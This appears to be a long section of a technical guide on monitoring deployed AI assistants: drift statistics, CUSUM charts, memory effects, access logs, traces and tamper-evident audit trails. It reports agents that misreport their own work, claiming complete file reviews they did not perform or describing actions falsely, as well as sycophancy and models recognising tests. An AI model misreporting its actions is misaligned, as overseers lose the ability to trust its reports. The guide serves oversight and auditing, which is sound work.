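Test items and endpoint checks use questions the company chose in advance. Staff ask other questions, in long conversations and with months of stored memory, and some faults appear only in those conditions. For example, single test questions would never have triggered the Claude Code bug that occurred only after a session had been idle.

### What real requests add

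In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) warn that hand-written test prompts can be narrow, unrepresentative or recognisable as tests. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers ran new models on past ChatGPT conversations to estimate how often each model would misbehave after release. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from banned content to deception. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, among problems whose frequency changed significantly, this method correctly predicted whether a problem would grow or shrink 92% of the time, compared with 54% for standard tests, which is close to chance. Models also recognised the standard tests as tests at least 98.9% of the time, but on replayed conversations they suspected a test about as often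 as in real use.

There is less evidence on the size of the changes. Where a rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay estimated it better than the previous model's rate did in 8 of 11 comparisons, and better than deliberately difficult prompts did in all 4 comparisons.

A deployer can do something similar on a small scale by keeping a few hundred real requests from the baseline month and sending them to the current assistant every month. Real conversations contain personal data, so she needs permission to use them. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* describes removing identifiers automatically and using only conversations from users who allow it. Replaying requests does not show how a user would have reacted to a different answer, and the baseline requests contain none of this month's new topics. She has to look at live traffic for those.

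### Comparing like with like

The main difficulty with live traffic is that users change too. Suppose the company assistant's rate of "I could not find this" replies jumps from 4.6% in March to 13.0% in April, just after the company announces a merger:

| Topic | Share of requests, March | "Not found" rate, March | Share of requests, April | "Not found" rate, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 60% | 2% | 45% | 4% |
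| Expenses | 35% | 4% | 30% | 4% |
| Merger | 5% | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| All | 100% | 4.6% | 100% | 13.0% |

To remove the effect of the new mix, the monitor applies April's rates to March's shares: 0.60 × 4% + 0.35 × 4% + 0.05 × 40% = 5.8%. Most of the rise therefore comes from input drift. The remaining 1.2 points come from leave questions, where the rate has doubled. This doubling is the change worth investigating, and the increase in merger questions would have hidden it in the overall rate.

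The assistant's overall failure rate can also fall when nothing has improved, for example if staff learn that it is bad at expense questions and stop asking them.

The same calculation works for languages and user groups. A new office that writes in Portuguese, or an intake of trainees who ask vaguer questions, can move every overall average. But combining categories soon makes the groups too small. Five topics, four languages and six departments make 120 combinations, so 400 graded answers a day would leave about three for each. It is better to use a few categories that matter and draw the daily sample in fixed proportions, so its topic mix always matches March's.

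The program that sorts requests into topics has to stay the same, or a change in its sorting will look like a change in the traffic. A new topic has no baseline. Requests can also change within a topic, such as when a new law makes leave questions harder. If the rate for leave questions rises, replaying the ones from March is a good way to find out whether the assistant or the questions changed.

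### Signals and their weaknesses

| Signal | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Length of answers | Lower reasoning effort, a new instruction in the prompt | Users ask for more summaries; a new model splits text into tokens differently, so words are a safer unit |
| Refusals | A stricter model or a new safety filter | A list of typical phrases misses new wording; users may make more improper requests |
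| Format failures | A change in the model or prompt | A correctly formatted answer can contain the wrong number |
| Tool calls | Skipped lookups, unusual settings | An outage or a renamed tool has the same effect; a call can succeed with a bad setting |
| Corrections by users | Wrong or unhelpful answers | Users correct only the errors they notice, and some give up without complaining |
| Graded samples | Falling accuracy | The grader may change, or may not know the right answer |

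Most of these signals take very little effort to collect because a program can count them for every request. Grading takes much more work but comes closest to measuring what the company wants to know, so it makes sense to grade a random sample and use the counts to choose additional conversations to read.

OpenAI uses users' moods in this second way. Its AI judges search past ChatGPT conversations for points where the user's tone worsens, then assess whether the model caused it. Conversations where the tone worsens are roughly twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models. This helps in deciding which conversations to read, but a worsening tone is weak evidence of a violation. If 1% of other conversations contained a violation, about 2% of the flagged ones would, and the rest would be false leads. OpenAI does not train its models to improve users' mood, which is sensible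 after the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

### Distances between sets of texts

Counting works only for changes that someone thought to count. A more general method uses embeddings, the lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. A month of answers becomes a cloud of points, and the monitor measures how far it has moved from the baseline cloud. One measure is the energy distance:

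D = 2 × d(A,B) − d(A,A) − d(B,B)

Here d(A,B) is the average distance between a baseline text and a current one, and the other two terms are the average distances within each set. If each embedding were a single number, with baseline texts at 0 and 2 and current texts at 1 and 3, the average distance between the sets would be (1 + 3 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1.5. Within each set it would be 1, counting each text's zero distance to itself, so D would be 2 × 1.5 − 1 − 1 = 1. If the two sets were identical, D would be 0.

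*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) defines this distance alongside the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Gao and colleagues used to compare endpoints. When computed on embeddings, both measures depend more on meaning than on exact wording, so they barely change when an answer is reworded but keeps the same content.

Another approach, used in *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026), is to pool the baseline and current texts, find each baseline text's nearest neighbour and count how often that neighbour is also from the baseline. With 250 texts in each set and no change, the expected count is 250 × 249/499, or about 125. If the current texts have moved away from the baseline texts, more baseline texts have another baseline text as their nearest neighbour, so the count rises.

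Zakharov and colleagues tried such tests on text, using a standard embedding model to compare scientific abstracts written by people with abstracts written by GPT-4. Most of the tests, including MMD, rarely missed the difference at moderate sample sizes. The large-sample formula for the new test's false alarm rate was unreliable on real embeddings, but a permutation test brought the rate back close to 5%.

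No test was best in every case. On artificial data with 250 points per set, MMD and a classical test of averages were best at detecting a shift in the average. The new test was best when only the spread had changed, where an older nearest-neighbour test almost completely failed. A company that does not know what kind of drift to expect therefore has reason to run more than one test and adjust for the extra false alarms.

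These results probably overstate the method's power to detect gradual drift, because abstracts by people and by GPT-4 differ much more than one assistant's answers from two different months. A company can measure the test's power on its own traffic by replacing, say, 5% of a month's answers with answers from a deliberately altered prompt and checking how often the test detects the change.

Comparing whole sets of texts can reveal a pattern too weak to see in any one text. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) applies this to customers who send many questions to copy a model. Each question looks plausible, but together they differ from ordinary traffic. Embeddings are much less useful for detecting factual errors. "You can take ten days" and "You can take twelve days" have similar embeddings, so an assistant could get every leave allowance wrong and the overall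 distribution would hardly change.

A monitor can separate input drift from behavioural drift by testing the requests alone and then the requests paired with their answers. If the pairs have drifted but the requests have not, the model's answers have changed. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) tested inputs and outcomes jointly on 137.5 million rows of data from the online shop Trendyol. Under strong drift, a fast version of MMD with a threshold set from drift-free data detected 80.4% of the changes, with a false alarm rate of 3.2%. Another distance, with a fixed threshold, gave false alarms about 10% of the time. The data were tables of product features, so the detection rate may not carry over to text, but setting the threshold from a period without drift is good practice for any distance.

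A distance does not show the monitor what changed. An older method, described in *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text* (Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2023), is more helpful for this. It divides the baseline embeddings into clusters, keeps the cluster centres fixed and tracks the share of new texts that fall into each. In the paper, using more than about ten clusters added little sensitivity. Newer tests make better use of the data, but with this method, when a cluster grows, the monitor knows which texts to read.

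### Fixed and rolling baselines

Many monitoring tools compare the latest data with the preceding few weeks. Such a rolling baseline adapts to seasons and to changes the company has approved, but it also adapts to drift. Suppose the assistant's failure rate starts at 5% and rises by 0.2 points every week, and the alarm goes off when the gap reaches 1 point:

| Week | Failure rate | Gap to the fixed baseline of 5% | Average of the previous four weeks | Gap to that average |
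|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 0 | 5.0% | 0 |
| 5 | 6.0% | 1.0 | 5.5% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 7.0% | 2.0 | 6.5% | 0.5 |
| 15 | 8.0% | 3.0 | 7.5% | 0.5 |
| 20 | 9.0% | 4.0 | 8.5% | 0.5 |

The alarm goes off in week 5 with the fixed baseline but never with the rolling baseline, because the rolling average climbs as fast as the failure rate and stays half a point below it. By week 20 the failure rate has almost doubled.

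The rolling baseline is still useful for detecting sudden jumps, especially when demand varies with the season, so the company can run it alongside the fixed one. After an approved change, such as a new model, the company has to set a new fixed baseline, which can hide drift. If someone resets the baseline to the current level every quarter, a slow decline goes unnoticed because each quarter's drop is small. Keeping the original baseline and reporting the distance from it at each reset prevents this.

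### The CUSUM chart

Even with a fixed baseline, noise can hide a small change. Suppose the company grades 400 answers a day, and the failure rate rises from 5% to 6%. Average daily failures rise from 20 to 24. By chance alone, the daily count has a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.05 × 0.95), or 4.36, so a day with 24 failures is not unusual even at the old 5% rate.

A common rule is to raise an alarm when one day's failure count is at least three standard deviations above the baseline, which here means 34 or more failures. At a true failure rate of 6%, this happens on about one day in 36. The rule uses only that day's count, so slightly high counts on earlier days do not contribute to an alarm.

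The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds them up. Let z be the day's difference from the baseline in standard deviations. The running total C after day t is

C_t = max(0, C_(t−1) + z_t − k)

and the alarm goes off when C exceeds a limit h. The allowance k, subtracted every day, pulls the total back down as long as the system is unchanged. The total never falls below zero, so a good spring does not hide a bad summer. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, sets k to half the shift one wants to detect, and cites a proof that no other chart with the same false alarm interval then detects that shift faster on average. The usual choice is k = 0.5 and h = 5.

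In numbers of failures, k is 2.2 and h is 21.8. Each day the monitor adds the number of failures, subtracts 22.2 (the baseline of 20 plus the allowance), and replaces a negative total with zero. In this invented series the true rate rises to 6% on day 4:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 19 | 23 | 17 | 26 | 22 | 29 | 20 | 25 | 27 | 18 | 28 | 23 | 21 | 30 |
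| Total | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 10.4 | 8.2 | 11.0 | 15.8 | 11.6 | 17.4 | 18.2 | 17.0 | 24.8 |

On day 14 the total passes 21.8, although no single day came near 34 failures. The chart also gives a rough starting date of day 4, the day after the total was last zero. Since then the average has been 22.2 + 24.8/11 = 24.5 failures a day, or 6.1%. Both estimates help whoever has to find the cause.

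| Rule | Average time to detect a rise from 5% to 6% | Average time between false alarms, upward alarms only | The same, with upward and downward alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day above three standard deviations | 36 days | 740 days | 370 days |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5 and h = 5 | 12 days | 940 days | 465 days |

The CUSUM is three times as fast and gives fewer false alarms. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the two-sided intervals, and the 940 days follow from an approximation in Bourazas's lecture. A CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm if nothing changes, whereas the betting tests limit the chance of ever raising one.

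For large jumps, the one-day rule is slightly quicker. If the rate rose by three standard deviations, to about 8.3%, the one-day rule would take 2 days on average to detect the change and the CUSUM 2.6. Bourazas notes that people often run both charts together. Both are slow to detect very small shifts. In a table by the statistics software company JMP, a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, here about 0.3 points, takes the CUSUM 139 days and the one-day rule 281. A steady climb also takes longer to detect than a step. If the rate rose by 0.2 points a week, the CUSUM would need roughly five weeks, because the first half point stays within the allowance.

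#### Where the false alarm figures go wrong

The intervals in the table assume that daily results follow a bell curve, vary only by chance and do not depend on each other, and that the company knows the baseline exactly. None of these assumptions holds for real traffic.

Counts of rare failures are skewed, with more very bad days than a bell curve predicts. The exact interval between false alarms for the one-day rule is about 480 days rather than 740, and the CUSUM's interval is shorter too. Bourazas gives a version of the CUSUM for counts. For a rise from 5% to 6% in 400 daily answers, it subtracts 21.9 failures a day, almost the same as above, but its limit must be calculated separately or found by simulation. The international standard for these charts, ISO 7870-4, also covers counts, according to iTeh Standards' *Control charts*.

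Day-to-day variation matters more. If the failure rate also moves by about one point from day to day for reasons unrelated to drift, the true standard deviation is 1.5 points instead of 1.1. A company that relies on the formula would get a false alarm about every 115 days. It should measure the standard deviation over a quiet period instead. With the correct value, false alarms become rare again, but detecting the rise takes about 21 days on average instead of 12.

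A bad day often follows another bad day, for instance when an outdated document stays in the index for a week. Bourazas shows that a correlation of 0.5 between consecutive days cut one chart's interval from a nominal 200 days to 38. The usual remedy is to predict each day from the ones before it and apply the chart to the prediction errors. For an office assistant, comparing Mondays with Mondays also removes some of the problem.

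The baseline is itself an estimate, with a typical error of about 0.2 points after 25 days of grading. If it were 0.2 points too low, an unchanged system would look slightly worse than its baseline every day and would trigger a false alarm about every 200 days.

To find out sooner whether a repair worked, the company can restart the total at half the limit instead of zero. For a shift of one standard deviation, this reduces the average detection delay from 10.4 days to 6.4, while the two-sided false alarm interval falls only from 465 days to 430.

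### Agents with long sessions or memory

An agent is a language model system that carries out a task in many steps, calling tools as it goes. Its own history can change its behaviour, because each step adds to the text the model reads, and stored memory carries over into later sessions. Measurements give mixed support to the common expectation that agents get steadily worse as a result.

#### A simulation of drift

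The most dramatic figures come from *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026), which simulated 847 multi-agent workflows and did not observe deployed systems. Drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions, and drifting systems completed 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones. The decline accelerated over time. Rath set the correct answers through the simulation's parameters and modelled the agents on the characteristics of older models such as GPT-4. The figures therefore follow from assumptions about how agents drift and cannot confirm that real agents do. The very small p-values mean only that chance variation between simulated runs does not explain the differences.

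*Agent Drift* also proposes an Agent Stability Index, a weighted average of 12 measures such as tool choice, answer length and how often people have to step in. It compares windows of 50 interactions with the first 20 and reports drift when the index stays below 0.75 for three windows. The measures are reasonable to record, and the baseline is fixed. But 20 interactions make a very noisy baseline, and the average can hide a large change in one measure, as the overall score did in Kaplan's trial.

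#### Measurements within a session

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 57 real coding sessions donated by 29 people. They copied each session at several points, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as which programming language it preferred, and then discarded the copy so the question could not affect the session. As a control, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of equal length. A grader model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to the manner of a programming assistant.

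In one session of 1,242 user turns, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real history than after the filler. Across all 57 sessions, the shift was present by a tenth of the way through and then shrank slightly, so a monitor designed to detect a slow decline over the session would have missed it. Replacing the older history with a summary made hardly any difference, with an average change of −0.03 across 169 replacements.

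The size of the shift depends heavily on the grader. In the full set, the main grader found an average gap of 0.165 points, but five graders disagreed even about its direction, and their combined estimate was about 1% of the scale. Programmatic checks give firmer evidence. In the long session, Anthropic's models often broke an instruction to output only a single command. Several other companies' models kept to the format but wrote far more, at least ten times as much in the strongest cases. A format check that didn't also record length would have missed this increase.

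In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) also found no steady decline. They measured how far the word probabilities of three open models moved away from those of GPT-4.1 during conversations. The gap fluctuated around a stable level, and reminding the models of their goal lowered that level, from an estimated 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B. The conversations lasted only about ten turns, so the result is weak evidence about an agent that works for weeks.

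#### Measurements of memory

Memory that persists between sessions is a better candidate for gradual drift. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, tested ten memory systems over 50 generated sessions, with some experiments running to 200. Accuracy generally fell, but for different reasons:

- Systems that rewrite their memory to keep it short lost facts. One lost 88% of them with GPT-4o mini.
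- A simple system that stores everything and searches it kept every fact, but its accuracy fell by 37 points because similar entries crowded out the right one.
- The same system gave an outdated value for more than half of the facts that had changed.
- Replacing the model halfway through made some self-rewriting memories lose facts they had kept until then. Systems that search stored text hardly changed.

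The simple system seldom replied that it did not know. It usually gave a well-formed answer containing someone else's value, so the rates of refusals and format failures would not have risen. The instruction to reply with only a value discouraged "I don't know" replies, which may exaggerate this pattern.

Stored memories can also affect unrelated actions. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models memories of a user's private habits, such as skimming novels, and then a professional task. An agent with the skimming memory might choose "quick" instead of "comprehensive" validation before a large update to a product catalogue. With such memories, 38 to 83% of the critical settings moved to a worse value, compared with 5 to 12% with neutral memories. The researchers had refined the scenarios to maximise this effect, so these rates are not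 estimates for ordinary use. Because a tool call can succeed even with worse settings, a monitor should record the settings of each call as well as the tool's name.

Accumulated memory can also help. In *MemGuard* (2026), agents that stored lessons from earlier tasks gradually overtook agents without memory over a series of tasks. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works and found more research on accumulating and retrieving stored information than on controlling or repairing it.

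A company cannot tell from live statistics alone whether memory has made a particular assistant worse. People who have used it for a year ask different questions from newcomers, and those it served badly may have left. The company can instead copy an old account, with permission, and ask the copy and a new account the same questions on the same day. A change at the provider affects both accounts, so a lasting gap in the quality of their answers suggests that memory is the cause. The questions should include tasks that depend on a stored fact without stating it, such as drafting an email to "my gym". Zhu and colleagues found that agents did worse on these tasks than on direct questions about the same facts, and that most of the failed drafts still looked complete.

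## Recording which data the system reads

The assistant can pass a behavioural test while reading files it never read before, such as the salary files in the earlier example. To notice such a change, the company needs an access log that records which identity read which data, when, and for which request. The log also helps explain wrong answers, because it shows which version of the handbook the assistant retrieved.

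### Why the assistant's own account is not enough

The easiest record to obtain is the assistant's own summary of what it looked at. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested how reliable such summaries are. The researchers gave 12 models file-review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, and asked each agent to report how it had scoped its review. All the files fitted into the models' context windows. The researchers leniently counted a file as opened if a single line unique to it had reached the agent.

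The agent did not open every file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those runs, its final response was misleading. About two-thirds of the misleading responses claimed a complete review, and the rest did not mention the unopened files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

Smyth and colleagues could measure this because the software around each model had recorded every tool call. Their result concerns agents that claimed reads they had not made. For data use, it matters more when agents leave out reads they did make, and the study does not show how often that happens.

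*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) treats the plan and final report as text the agent wrote, and the log as the sequence of tool calls it executed. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) found that 10.3% of the user reports it analysed described an agent giving a false account of its own actions. Like the incidents described earlier, these reports cannot be used to estimate a failure rate.

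At least one record therefore has to come from software that the model does not control. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a way to combine such a record with the agent's own account. Separate programs intercept every tool call and shell command, and a later comparison matches them with the steps the agent reported. This identifies hidden actions, which the agent took but did not report, and fabricated ones, which it reported but did not take. The comparison does not verify the agent's stated reasons.

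### Five places to record a read

The company can record reads at five points on the path of a request, and each leaves gaps.

| Recording point | What the record can contain | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Data store, such as the file server or payroll database | Reads by any program, the account used, refused attempts | The question behind the read; reads of copies kept elsewhere |
| Retrieval layer, which searches the document index | The search text, the passages returned and their ranking | Reads through other tools; which passages the harness later dropped |
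| Tool gateway, a checkpoint for tool calls | The tool, its settings, the result, the decision to allow or refuse | Anything that takes another route, such as a shell command |
| Application, meaning the harness | The user, the question, memory, passages, prompt and answer | Steps the developers did not think to record; reads by other programs |
| Model provider | The text that reached the model; tools that run on the provider's servers | Usually the source of the text and the user's permissions; the deployer may have no access to the record |

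Copies of data cause many of the gaps in access records. When the company loaded its handbook into the document index, the file server recorded a read by the indexing program. Staff have since asked the assistant thousands of questions about the handbook. The assistant reads the copy in the index, so the file server has recorded none of those reads.

If the assistant looks up an employee's salary in March and stores it in memory, it can repeat the figure in June without contacting the payroll system. The harness should therefore log memory reads as well, with a pointer to the source of each stored fact.

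In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 16 approaches to logging agents. Most record from inside the application, where task information is readily available. A gateway or a monitor in the operating system can also record activity that the developers did not instrument, but someone then has to work out which task each event belonged to. Few approaches combine both kinds of record, and few record permissions.

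For the company assistant, a sensible minimum is one record in the harness and one at the data store or gateway, matched by request number. If the gateway shows 1,000 payroll lookups in a week and the harness shows 990, the company should find out where the other ten came from.

Researchers have found that commercial audit logs can omit reads, so a company should test its own logs. It can place an invented document in the index, ask a question that only this document answers, and check that the read appears in every log that should record it. The test should cover different ways of reaching the document, such as a search, a summary and a direct request to open the file.

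### A log record for one question

When the employee asks, "How many days of parental leave can I take?", the harness could write this record for the handbook search:

| Field | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Request number | r-58213 | Joins this record to those of the payroll system and the provider |
| Time | 16 November 2026, 09:14:07 UTC | Puts events from different systems in order |
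| User | Employee 4127, sales department | Shows who asked, and in what role at that time |
| Agent identity | Policy assistant, instance 3 | Separates the assistant's reads from the employee's own |
| Delegated authority | Read staff policies and her own leave balance, until 09:24 | Shows what the assistant could do on her behalf |
| Purpose | Answer staff policy questions; topic: leave | Allows a check of the read against its reason |
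| Document and version | Staff handbook, version 7, label "internal" | Identifies the text as it stood that morning |
| Passages returned | 112, 113 and 240; the harness sent 112 and 113 to the model | Separates what the search found from what the model received |
| Permission decision | Allowed under the rule "all staff" | Shows which rule applied |
| Model and prompt version | The model ID in the response; system prompt 31 | Links the read to the configuration |

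The payroll lookup gets its own record with the same request number. Refused reads need records too, because a sudden run of refusals may mean that someone is probing for files or that an administrator has changed a permission by mistake.

Purpose is the hardest field to fill in. The harness can log which product the request came through, and a classifier can assign a topic, but neither shows why the employee asked. If the model writes the purpose, the record again relies on the model's own account. It is safer to record the fixed purpose the company approved for the assistant, alongside the topic.

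A log can contain almost every read and still be of little use if it omits key details about each one. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) distinguish coverage, the share of relevant actions in the record, from fidelity, the share of required fields available for each recorded action. If the assistant makes 1,000 reads and the log contains 980 of them with half the required fields empty, coverage is 98% and fidelity is 50%. They note that many existing agent systems and monitoring tools record actions but omit fields needed to reconstruct them.

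A single missing field can also make a rule impossible to check. If only payroll staff may read salary files through the assistant, but no record anywhere includes the user's role, an auditor cannot tell whether a read broke the rule, and logging more reads in the same format will not help. An auditor checking the Copilot incident in early 2026 would have needed the confidentiality label and the policy decision, since the users were entitled to read the emails themselves.

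A more detailed log is also more attractive to a thief. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a complete log may contain the task, the model's intermediate reasoning, retrieved personal data and details of access tokens. The record above therefore gives passage numbers instead of the passages. Some systems store a hash, a short code calculated from the text, but this protects short values poorly. Anyone who obtains the log can hash every value from "1 day" to "60 days" and see which one matches an employee's leave balance. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this, as long as the key is not stored in the log.

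### The person behind the request

Many applications connect to other systems through a service account, which is an account for a program instead of a person. Suppose 300 employees use an assistant that looks up payroll records through one account named "svc-assistant". The payroll log shows 2,000 lookups in a month, all by svc-assistant. The account name in the log would be the same whether one employee made 400 of those lookups to look up colleagues or every employee made six or seven.

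The shared account also weakens the permission check. The account must have access to every record that any user might legitimately need, so the payroll system cannot check whether the current user is allowed to see a given record. Only the harness can apply that user's limits, and a fault in the harness exposes everything the account can access.

When the assistant signs in as the employee, the payroll log shows the employee's name but not whether she or the assistant opened the record. Such a log cannot be used to check a rule that applies only to the assistant, like the ban on Copilot processing confidential emails.

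In delegation, the employee or the company grants the assistant limited authority. The assistant presents an access token, a digital pass that identifies both the employee and the assistant, so the payroll system can check the employee's rights and the assistant's limits separately. *On-behalf-of identity at machine speed*, from Oleria, a company that sells identity software, describes tokens with an "act" field for the agent. If one agent passes a task to another, these fields nest inside each other and preserve the whole chain.

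The chain of agents matters because the last one may have no information about the user. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that hands a task to a second agent, which calls an outside service and receives sensitive data. If the log records only the second agent's call, nobody can trace the request to its origin. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that every handover be logged with the calling agent, the receiving agent, the step that started the task, the permissions and the outcome.

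Standards for agent identity are still being developed. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) recommends a short-lived, unique identity for each agent, because an agent may act for many users at once. The IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), an internet standards draft, describes systems that preserve the user's identity, use it in permission decisions and record it in audit trails.

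In February, NIST published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The project would examine ways to trace an action first to the agent and then to the person who delegated the authority, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the concept paper drew over 600 formal responses.

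Some reads are not requested by a user. For example, when a nightly job refreshes the document index, the log should record the job and the person or team that authorised it, instead of leaving the user field empty.

### Linking the steps of a request

A trace is the linked record of all the steps taken to answer one request. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for such records, calls each step a span. Every span has its own number, the number of the trace it belongs to, and normally the number of the span that started it. The trace for the parental-leave question might look like this:

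| Span | Started by | Information recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Answer the question | – | User, agent identity, total time |
| 2. Read memory | 1 | Stored facts returned |
| 3. Search the handbook | 1 | Passages, document version, permission decision |
| 4. First model call | 1 | Model, prompt version, request for a tool |
| 5. Look up leave balance | 1 | Tool, settings, result |
| 6. Query the payroll database | 5 | Account, record read, permission decision |
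| 7. Second model call | 1 | Model, prompt version, response number |

Each component has to pass the trace number along with the request. When the harness calls the payroll system, it sends the number, and the payroll system writes it into its own record. If a component fails to pass the number on, an investigator has to match records by time. At busy moments, several employees' lookups may fall within the same second, so timestamps may not be enough to tell them apart.

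OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* defines standard fields for language model calls, including the model that generated the response, the response ID and the retrieved documents. Recording the model named in the response is useful because the name in the request may point to different model versions over time. The documentation's example lists only an ID and a relevance score for each retrieved document, so the company would have to add document versions and permission decisions itself.

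Prompts and answers can contain private information. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, an older version of the standard, makes capturing them optional and requires software that captures them to provide a way to turn this off. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* still gives the conventions for model calls "Development" status, so field names may change. A company that renames a field should keep a table of old and new names so that it can compare records from before and after the change.

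Companies often keep only a sample of their traces to save storage. This is reasonable for measuring speed, but a 5% sample would miss a single improper read 95% of the time. Access records should therefore go into a separate, complete log, which can be much smaller than the full traces.

### Provenance graphs

A trace shows which step started which, but it does not necessarily show where a piece of data came from or where it went next. A provenance graph records these connections. The most widely used model is PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which has three basic classes:

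- An entity is a piece of data, such as version 7 of the handbook, a passage or an answer.
- An activity is a process, such as indexing, a search or a model call.
- An agent is a person or program responsible for an activity, here the employee or the assistant.

Named relations connect them. In the example, the indexing job *used* handbook version 7 and *generated* passage 112. The second model call *used* a prompt containing that passage and *generated* the answer, which is *attributed* to the assistant. If the company later finds an error in version 7, it can follow these relations to every answer whose prompt included the faulty passage. It can also trace a wrong answer back to the document.

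In *PROV-AGENT*, Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) added prompts, model calls, responses and tools to the W3C provenance model. Their open-source software records these when a developer adds a short marker to each tool's code and wraps the calls to the language model. They demonstrated it on a metal 3D-printing process under development at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. After each layer, a physics model calculates and scores possible control settings, and GPT-4o chooses between them. Each choice informs the next, so a single error can spread through the whole part.

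The researchers showed how five kinds of query would work, such as finding the prompt behind a surprising decision or every later step that a faulty decision affected. They ran the queries on a workflow that mimicked the printing process, because the live link between sensors and simulation was unfinished. Their evaluation was preliminary, and they did not report the overhead of recording or how often the graph was incomplete.

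Some links in a provenance graph are more trustworthy than others. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish links that the software recorded, links that a person or model inferred afterwards, and links that the agent declared itself. They consider the agent's own declarations the weakest. The software can record that a model call used passage 112, but in PROV "used" means only that the passage was an input. Showing that the answer would have been different without the passage requires an experiment.

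### Making changes to the log visible

An administrator who wants to hide an improper read, or an attacker who has taken over the assistant, may try to edit the log. A hash chain makes such edits visible. To get each record's fingerprint, the software applies a hash function, H, to the previous fingerprint and the record's own content:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), record_i)

Real systems use a function such as SHA-256, whose fingerprints are 256 bits long. A toy function is enough to show the principle. Multiply the previous fingerprint by 10, add the number of the document read, divide by 97 and keep the remainder. The chain starts from 1. Suppose someone later changes the second record from document 45, a salary file, to document 44, the holiday policy:

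| Record | Document read | Fingerprint | Document after the edit | Recalculated fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 22 | 12 | 22 |
| 2 | 45 | 71 | 44 | 70 |
| 3 | 7 | 38 | 7 | 28 |

An auditor who recalculates the chain gets 70 for the second record, while the log still contains 71. The log would also fail the check if that record were deleted, because the third record's fingerprint would then be 33 instead of 38. The toy function is easy to defeat, since document 142 also gives 71. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a different record with the same fingerprint.

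The chain alone does not stop someone who can rewrite the whole file. She can change the salary entry and recalculate every later fingerprint, and the log will still pass the check. She can also delete the last 50 records, because a chain that ends early is still consistent. To detect both, the company can send the latest fingerprint every hour to a separate system, where the log's administrators cannot change it. Any edit or deletion of records before the last saved fingerprint will then show up.

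Nian and colleagues rank log protection on four levels: none, append-only storage, hash chains, and digital signatures. A signature lets an outsider check who signed a record, as long as an attacker can't access the signing key. Only two of the approaches they surveyed offered hash chains or digital signatures.

Recording tool calls can add little delay. In one reported test, a gateway checked each call against policy before the call ran and wrote signed, hash-chained records. Over 1,000 calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A model call typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds. The gateway also wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. These errors come from the policy check, so a gateway used only for logging would avoid them.

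A hash chain protects records once they are in the log, but it cannot reveal a read that was never logged, so the company still needs to compare records from different points.

### A design for audit trails

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose a wider record that covers a model's whole life, from the choice of training data to incidents in service. It has three layers:

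1. **Capture.** Small programs called emitters write an event when, for example, training starts, someone deploys a model or a setting changes. People record their decisions in the same log, including approvals, exceptions to a rule and formal statements of compliance.
2. **Store.** The log accepts new events only at the end and links them in a hash chain. Each event has a time, a system, an actor, a type, and numbers that identify the model, dataset and deployment. Signatures are optional.
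3. **Use.** An auditor checks the chain, filters the events for one deployment and reconstructs what changed and who approved it.

Companies that cannot share their full logs can exchange signed references. A provider might give a deployer a log entry number and a model file's fingerprint, so the deployer can later show which version it received without seeing the provider's training data.

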